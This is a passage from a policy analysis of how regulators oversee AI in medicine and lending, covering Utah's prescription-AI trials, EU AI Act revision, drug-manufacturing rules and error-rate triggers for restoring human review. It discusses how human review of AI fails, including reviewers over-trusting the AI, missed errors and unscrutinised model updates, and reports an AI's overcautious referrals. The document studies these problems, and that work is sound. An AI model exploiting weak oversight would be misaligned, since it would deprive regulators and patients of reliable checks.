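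The safety reports were also reassuring, though limited. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the trial, states that about three months after launch, the office had heard of no serious incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement between the AI and a physician as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to mislead the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

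### The doctors' objections and the replies

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board wrote that each renewal requires a fresh clinical decision, because a patient's dose, side effects or other medicines may have changed. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. This complaint seems justified, particularly since Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its results with the board.

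The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It also invites the board to examine the data. The physician's approval of every renewal is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it does not answer the board's concern about what happens when physicians no longer approve renewals in advance.

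Other groups focused on that later step. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected to treating renewals as a low-risk administrative task. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued that agreement rates alone can't establish safety and that reviewers may trust the AI too much. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on missed problems, medication errors and effects on disadvantaged groups before anyone reduced physician review. A longer first phase could provide much of that evidence, so the college's demand is more an objection to advancing after only 250 patients than to the trial itself.

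Doctronic's founders told critics that they had chosen the medicines conservatively and left out all injectables. They also argued that patients miss doses because renewals are hard to get. According to the proposal, all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least some areas. Without an AI renewal, some patients may miss their medicine for a few weeks, so a fair trial should also count the harm from delays.

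Utah officials based their decision to start the trial partly on a company comparison in which the AI's treatment plans matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Medical Economics (2026). This evidence was less relevant than it looked, because deciding how to treat a new sore throat is a different task from noticing that someone should stop a drug they have taken for years.

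The state changed the trial after the objections. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. In May, the office examined in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and better use of records is among the improvements listed in the slides for the board.

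The office also changed the test for leaving the first phase. The original threshold was 250 prescriptions across all 191 medicines, an average of little more than one each, so the AI could have advanced with almost no record on many of them. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move.

### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

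In October 2026, Utah let an AI system from Nolla Health diagnose acne and issue new prescriptions. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported that it was one of three health trials approved around that time that could eventually run without human review of each case. Starting a treatment usually takes more judgement than renewing one, so the office set narrower limits. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, and must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The office calls these automatic limits "hard stops".

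*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The office's FAQ instead describes two independent physicians approving each prescription at first and a monthly sample of at least 10% at the end. Before physicians can stop approving prescriptions in advance, they must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time across "hundreds of cases", with no missed hard stops. The office should correct whichever description is wrong so that outsiders can tell whether Nolla is following the stages.

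Some terms for other companies are stricter than Doctronic's. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs, and requires it to give data to outside auditors whom the office has vetted. A third company, Legion Health, has the most demanding pass marks for agreement, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

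| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals | Renewals | New acne prescriptions |
| Approval in advance | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medicine group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |
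| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Doctronic's results show that the counting method can determine whether a system passes. Its 91% agreement would fail both other companies' tests, while its 97% would pass Nolla's but fail Legion's. A regulator should therefore define agreement before the trial starts, including how to handle cases where two physicians disagree.

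### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the AI makes a harmful error in a share p of cases. The chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 cases without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. The last column below shows the chance that a trial would include at least one case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000.

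| Cases with no harmful error | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 12% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

If none of Nolla's first 100 patients were harmed, that would rule out an AI that harms one patient in ten. But if the true rate of harm were 3%, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a harmful prescription before a physician looked at it. The first 500 cases would probably not reveal rarer harms. If an AI that renewed a million prescriptions a year made a fatal mistake once in 10,000, it would kill 100 people a year, but a trial of 500 cases would have a 95% chance of including no such mistake.

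The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the AI will handle later. Doctronic reported that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the AI makes an error about a patient's kidney disease, it may repeat that error in each renewal, so 250 prescriptions can provide much less evidence than prescriptions for 250 different patients. Early users may also be younger or more comfortable with technology than later ones.

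Finally, the formula includes only the errors that reviewers notice. If they catch a share d of the errors, the limit becomes 3/(d·n). At a catch rate of 50%, 500 cases with no detected errors are compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2%, twice the figure in the table. A regulator can estimate d before relying on the reviewers' record by planting errors and counting how many they catch.

An agreement rate has a margin of error. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 11%. The agreement rate also counts trivial and dangerous disagreements equally. Nolla's separate requirement of no missed hard stops helps with this, although it covers only dangers the designers anticipated.

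### When the model changes

A record of 500 safe cases applies to the version of the AI that handled them. An update can fix one error and introduce another, even if the company only meant to make the questions clearer.

Doctronic's referrals show how this could happen. After physicians found 31% of them too cautious, one of the company's founders said it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Those referrals make up about 9% of all requests, so the AI might then approve 81% instead of 72%. The change could help patients, but the additional approvals would be cases the earlier version had referred as too doubtful to approve, and its agreement rate on easier cases would be weak evidence about them.

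Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it received at the start. Utah requires written approval for changes to a company's proposal, but a company can change its model substantially without changing the proposal. The regulator could require notice of every update and a rerun of a fixed set of test cases. If an update affects which cases the AI approves, physicians could go back to approving that type of case in advance until the updated AI has a new record. Restarting all the stages after every correction would be excessive and would discourage companies from fixing faults.

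### AI Live Testing in the United Kingdom

The FCA runs a related scheme for financial firms called AI Live Testing, whose first participants included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. It mainly lets firms test AI under existing rules with the regulator's support, whereas Utah sets some rules aside. A separate scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, gives firms computing power and data for earlier experiments. The FCA drew on both schemes for the examples of good and poor practice it published in October 2026, so firms that did not take part can learn from them too.

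The British approach suits uses where no rule requires a person to approve each decision. A bank could test, without a waiver, whether reviewing a tenth of its AI's answers to customers works as well as reviewing all of them. If the test went badly, however, the FCA would have no waiver to withdraw and would have to rely on its ordinary supervisory powers. In Utah, ending the agreement removes the company's protection at once.

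### Who takes part, who judges and who bears the errors

Companies apply to join these trials, and those with weak products are less likely to volunteer. A good result for Doctronic is therefore poor evidence that AI renewals in general are safe. Utah avoids this problem by limiting each agreement to one company and one product, but legislators will be tempted to generalise when they later consider a permanent rule.

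The host may also want the trial to succeed. Utah's office must foster innovation as well as protect the public, and it had about 40 more proposals to evaluate when it prepared its slides for the medical board. Officials told the board that the state has no interest in any company's finances, which may well be true, but an office can become attached to a programme that has made it nationally known. Other supervisors may not step in. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

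So far, the office does not look especially lenient. Seven months after launch, Doctronic's trial was still in its first phase, and the office had made that phase harder to leave. It had also named Mello, one of the trial's critics, as an adviser. The office will find it harder to stay strict if a company narrowly misses a pass mark after spending a year in the trial. If an outside evaluator published the results before the office made its decision, the miss would be more difficult to excuse.

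Patients are harmed by the AI's errors, while the company gets most of the financial benefit of fewer reviews. Utah requires companies to self-insure or buy insurance against harm from the AI, and patients keep their right to sue. But Mello found Doctronic's contract unclear about who is accountable for an injury. The right to sue also helps only patients who realise that the AI made a mistake, and someone who feels worse after a prescription renewal may blame the illness.

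### Conditions for loosening review

Utah's experience suggests several conditions that a regulator could set before a trial begins:

- The company has to meet a numerical limit on harmful errors as well as a minimum agreement rate.
- Physicians who don't work for the company judge a random sample of cases, including ones that its own reviewers approved, and decide before they see the AI's answer.
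- The record covers the same version of the AI, kinds of patients and medicines to which lighter review will apply.
- The regulator decides whether to advance, and reaching a certain number of cases is never enough by itself.
- Specific events restore full review automatically.

Utah already has a version of the last condition. A company in its newer trials must report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. This works well for harms that somebody notices, but a gradual decline is harder to detect with the small samples of the final stage. If 1% of 1,000 monthly renewals were harmful and physicians checked a random 100 of them, the sample would have about a 35% chance of containing no harmful renewals.

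The acceptable error rate should depend on how much harm an error could cause. For a mild acne cream that a patient can stop using, a limit of 0.6% may be good enough, provided the hard stops work. For a blood thinner, the same limit could mean up to six dangerous renewals per thousand. A regulator could therefore let physicians stop approving allergy tablets in advance after a few hundred good cases, but require advance approval for blood thinners until there have been tens of thousands.

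## Keeping the requirements current as AI changes

A list of uses or a limit on errors reflects the AI that existed when the regulator wrote it. Developers release new models every few weeks, while even a quick consultation takes months. The regulator therefore needs a way to revise its requirements without having to keep up with every release.

### How fast AI is changing

To measure AI progress, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of largely software tasks, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer tasks with checkable answers.

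At that rate, the length grows about tenfold (2^(12/3.6)) between annual reviews. It slightly more than doubles in the four months the FSB took to consult on its practices and publish them.

The rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change of 10% either way would put annual growth between about eight and thirteen times. The task lengths are less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

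None of this measures how reliable AI is in medicine or lending. METR's main figure is the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, and no regulator would accept a prescription system that was right only half the time. A credit model decides each application almost instantly, so the length of task it can handle hardly matters. In a year, AI agents could go from ten-hour tasks to hundred-hour tasks while 2% of a lender's automated refusals were still wrong.

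The fastest gains have also come where a computer can check the answer. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding whether a patient should stop taking a drug is more like designing those tests than fixing a program, which a computer can check by running it.

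Even in software companies, AI may do less well on everyday work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from the projections, which rely on a second index, but the gap is still a good reason not to base legal deadlines on a chart.

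The trend still matters for human oversight, because firms will keep finding uses that nobody listed. An agent that could only draft a letter to a borrower last year may be able to negotiate a repayment plan this year. Also, if a reviewer approves an agent's work once per task and the tasks become ten times longer, each approval covers ten times as much work, and the reviewer may have no more time to check it.

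### How the EU can change its list

*Article 112* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether to change the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether to add areas to the annex or widen existing ones. It must review the whole Act by 2 August 2029.

Article 7 lets the Commission change the uses itself through a delegated act, a measure that needs no new legislation. The conditions depend on the direction of the change:

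- To add or modify a use, the Commission must show that it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already on the list.
- To remove a use, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

Before adding a use, the European Commission has to weigh the AI Act's criteria, such as how widely people will use the system, how much harm it could do, how autonomously it acts and whether a person can override it. Novelty or public concern is not enough, according to the Commission's first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Parliament or the Council can then block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

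It makes sense for removing a use to be harder than adding one. The firms affected will complain and supply evidence if the Commission adds a use by mistake, but the people affected by a mistaken removal may never learn that they have lost a protection.

The restriction to eight areas is harder to defend. Companion chatbots for lonely adults, for example, arguably fall outside all of them. However much harm these chatbots did, the Commission could not add them to the list and would have to propose a new law.

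Guidance is easier to change because the Commission can update the examples in its guidelines without a vote in Parliament, either on its own initiative or when member states ask. But the examples can only interpret the list, so they cannot add uses to it.

### What has happened so far

The first annual review came too early to be of much use. Many member states told the Commission they saw no need to change Annex III, largely because the high-risk rules did not apply yet and nobody had experience with them. The evidence was also old, because the Commission consulted the member states at meetings in May and June 2025 but did not publish the review until 20 May 2026. At the current rate, METR's measure would have grown about tenfold in that time. The Commission also consulted the public and studied databases of AI incidents.

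Most of the member states at one of those meetings also saw no need to change the Act's list of banned practices. In July 2026, EU legislators added two bans, on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. They cited the spread of "nudification" apps. The member states may have been right in the spring of 2025, but a yearly review that relies on year-old answers can easily miss a change like the spread of these apps.

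The Commission has also been late with its guidance, and published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems 106 days after the legal deadline.

The European Union's high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The delays are 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for products, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 22-fold in 16 months.

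The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow work by member states in setting up their authorities. These are failures of preparation and do not show that the duties were wrong. The Commission had proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. The legislators made that latest date the fixed start date instead. This rules out an earlier start, but firms can plan around a fixed date more easily than around an announcement that might come at any time.

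The new law also confirms a generous exemption for older systems. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties apply must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppose that in November 2027 a supplier launches software that ranks job applicants. It could sell the software to private employers for years without meeting the human oversight duties, as long as it did not change the design. If it improved the screen that recruiters use to question a ranking, it might lose the exemption.

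### A line drawn by type of technology

European drug regulators proposed to deal with changing AI by keeping it out of the most sensitive tasks. In July 2025, they and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, published a draft AI annex to their rules on good manufacturing practice. The draft, *Annex 22*, covers critical tasks, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

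For these tasks, the draft would allow only static, deterministic models. A static model does not learn while it is in use, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. A factory could therefore use a frozen image model to reject cracked vials, but not one that kept learning from the vials it inspected. The draft also says firms should not use generative AI or large language models for critical tasks.

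In non-critical work, such as drafting a training manual, a firm could use a language model if qualified staff were responsible for checking that its output was suitable. In critical work, a permitted model could advise a person who makes the decision. If the firm tested the model less because a person was involved, it would have to monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any manual job. It would also have to keep records and might have to review every output. This is sensible because a firm could not use human review to justify less testing without checking that the reviewers do the job well.

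The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 96% of cracked vials, a camera system that catches 94% would fail. The firm therefore has to know how well its inspectors did, which many firms have probably never measured.

Separating models by type has practical advantages. An inspector can check whether a model is frozen, and test results for a frozen model stay valid as long as the inputs and the process around it stay the same. But a deterministic model can still be inaccurate, and could make the same mistake about every vial from a new glass supplier. Engineers can also freeze a language model and choose settings that make its output repeatable or nearly so, yet the draft would exclude it by name. As Certavixx Technologies warned the FSB, rules based on technology can control the wrong things.

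The consultation on the draft ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, stakeholders supported potentially allowing generative AI and language models in drug manufacturing, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reassessing the draft's exclusion of them. The agency held a workshop on the subject on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Scilife, which sells software to drug manufacturers, says that the workshop did not change the draft and that EMA is still considering the comments. IntuitionLabs (2026), another vendor, reports that no final version had replaced the draft by August 2026.

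Manufacturers would save money by using language models more widely, but that does not make their argument wrong. Regulators could test it by letting a firm try a language model on one critical task, with a person approving every output, and comparing the results with the existing process. The firm would have to run each test case several times, because a model that answers a question correctly once may answer it differently the next time.

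In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI agents to draft specifications and records without adequate human review, IntuitionLabs reported. The FDA could act without updating its requirements to cover AI agents, because American drug manufacturers already had a long-standing general duty to review such documents.

### Review dates, expiry clauses and triggers

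A regulator can decide in advance what will cause it to reconsider a requirement. The main options can work together.

| Method | What starts the revision | Main advantage | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed review date | The calendar | Everyone has time to prepare evidence | It comes too early or too late, and may change nothing |
| Expiry clause | A rule or permission is about to lapse | Someone has to make a decision | Protection can lapse because legislators are busy |
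| Incident trigger | A serious harm | It responds to real events | It misses harms that nobody notices |
| Model-change trigger | An update or a new supplier | It can act before anyone suffers harm | Firms delay improvements or call them minor |
| Error-rate trigger | A measured rate passes a limit | It works for any technology | It needs honest sampling and enough cases |

An expiry clause helps whoever gains from delay. A firm that dislikes an oversight requirement that lapses after three years only has to hold up the renewal, whereas a firm whose permission to review fewer cases is due to lapse has to produce evidence to keep it. Regulators should therefore put expiry dates mainly on permissions and exemptions, as Utah did with its 12-month agreements. The EU's expiry clause for the Commission's power under Article 7 is weaker, because the power, which lasts five years from August 2024,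 renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Incident triggers work best for visible harms, such as a payment agent that empties an account. They work badly for lending, because a wrongly refused borrower usually cannot tell that the software made a mistake and so never reports it.

The drug regulators' draft handles model changes better than the AI Act's exemption for older systems does. It would require a manufacturer to evaluate every change to the model or the process around it, and to justify any decision not to retest. A small correction would need only a small test, so the manufacturer would have little reason to put off the correction. Under the AI Act, a supplier with an older system has no new duties until a change counts as significant, at which point they all apply at once.

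### A sample trigger

The lending example can show how an error-rate trigger might work (all figures are illustrative). The lender's software refuses 60,000 applicants a quarter, and the regulator has allowed it to send only the least certain tenth to a reviewer. About 0.6% of the other 54,000 refusals are wrong. With the same costs and catch rate as before, reviewing these refusals breaks even at an error rate p where

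p × 0.40 × $5,000 = $12 + (1 − p) × 0.01 × $1,000

which gives p ≈ 1.1%. The regulator could therefore set the limit just above that:

1. Each quarter, auditors whom the regulator chooses recheck a random 1,000 of the refusals that nobody reviewed, without seeing the software's score.
2. If they find 12 or more wrong refusals, the lender must tell the regulator within five working days and start reviewing every refusal.
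3. The regulator must decide within 30 days whether full review should continue, and publish its reasons.
4. If the regulator misses that deadline, full review continues, but the lender can ask a tribunal to order a decision.

If the true rate stays at 0.6%, the auditors will find about six errors each quarter on average. The chance of finding 12 or more is about 2%, so the lender would face a false alarm about once every 12 years. If the rate doubles, the chance of setting off the trigger is about 54% in the first quarter and 79% by the end of the second. If it triples, the chance in the first quarter is about 95%. A larger sample would detect a doubling sooner but cost more.

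At $12 per case, the sample costs $12,000 a quarter, although a careful recheck may cost more. A month of full review would add 18,000 cases and cost $216,000. That expense gives the lender a strong reason to keep its error rate down, but also a reason to prefer lenient auditors, so the lender should not choose the auditors. Auditors will miss some errors, so the regulator should test them with planted errors and adjust the limit.

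A consumer group, an ombudsman or the lender's own reviewers should be able to request an extra recheck ahead of schedule by submitting, for example, 20 similar complaints from the same quarter. The regulator would have ten working days to accept or refuse the request and give its reasons. An accepted request would start the recheck, and a full review would follow only if the auditors found enough errors. Without that condition, a competitor could force the lender to spend $216,000 by collecting weak complaints.

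Short deadlines matter because errors continue while officials decide. Under the new EU law, the AI Office, which supervises some AI systems for the Commission, should tell a national authority within four months whether it will act on a request. In that time, this lender's software would refuse 72,000 people without review. At an error rate of 1.2%, about 860 of those refusals would be wrong, compared with about 220 in one month.

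Quarterly sampling is too slow for irreversible harms. A single serious incident should immediately restore full review, as it does in Utah's newer medical trials.

The regulator should also be able to reopen a permission when its basis changes. The new EU law lets the AI Office reopen a case that it settled with a company if the facts have materially changed, the company has broken its commitments, or the company supplied incomplete or misleading information. All three grounds would suit a lender's permission to review fewer refusals. For example, the regulator could reopen the permission if it had approved the software only for small loans and the lender started using it for mortgages.

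### Stable duties and changeable lists

Firms can reasonably object that they cannot invest in oversight if the requirements keep changing. The EU's postponement supports their objection. The law delaying the deadline appeared nine days before the old one, "at the very last minute", as Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* put it. A company that had already trained reviewers for August 2026 had spent money that a less careful competitor could keep for another 16 months. If this happens again, more firms will decide to save money by waiting, and fewer will be ready when a deadline does take effect.

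Frequent revision also rewards lobbying, because a firm that loses the argument one year can try again the next.

These objections are strongest when a revision changes what firms have to do. A regulator can avoid much of the problem by keeping the duties stable and changing only the list of uses they apply to. For example, it could always require firms to give reviewers enough time and authority, measure errors, and offer an appeal. If it later added overdraft limits to the list, a lender could adapt the review screens and records it had built for loans. The lender would still have to hire more reviewers, but it would know how to comply. The AI Act roughly follows this plan, since the Commission can change the uses in Annex III but only legislators can change the oversight duties in Article 14.

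Lobbyists would then concentrate on the list. Conditions like those in Article 7 limit their influence, since a firm that wants its product removed needs evidence that the risk has fallen. The regulator could also consider requests to change the list only once a year, except in emergencies, and publish the evidence for each. New entries could take effect after a fixed notice period, such as six months, so that firms know how soon an ordinary change could apply to them.

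Stable duties can also preserve a form of oversight that has stopped working. A law requiring a person to approve every command from a coding agent would have locked in the kind of review in which Claude Code's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The duty should specify what oversight has to achieve, such as a minimum catch rate for serious errors, and a part of the rule that the regulator can change should specify the form it takes. The drug regulators' requirement that a model do at least as well as the process it replaces could stay in force for decades, but their exclusion of language models from critical tasks would fit better on a list with a review date.
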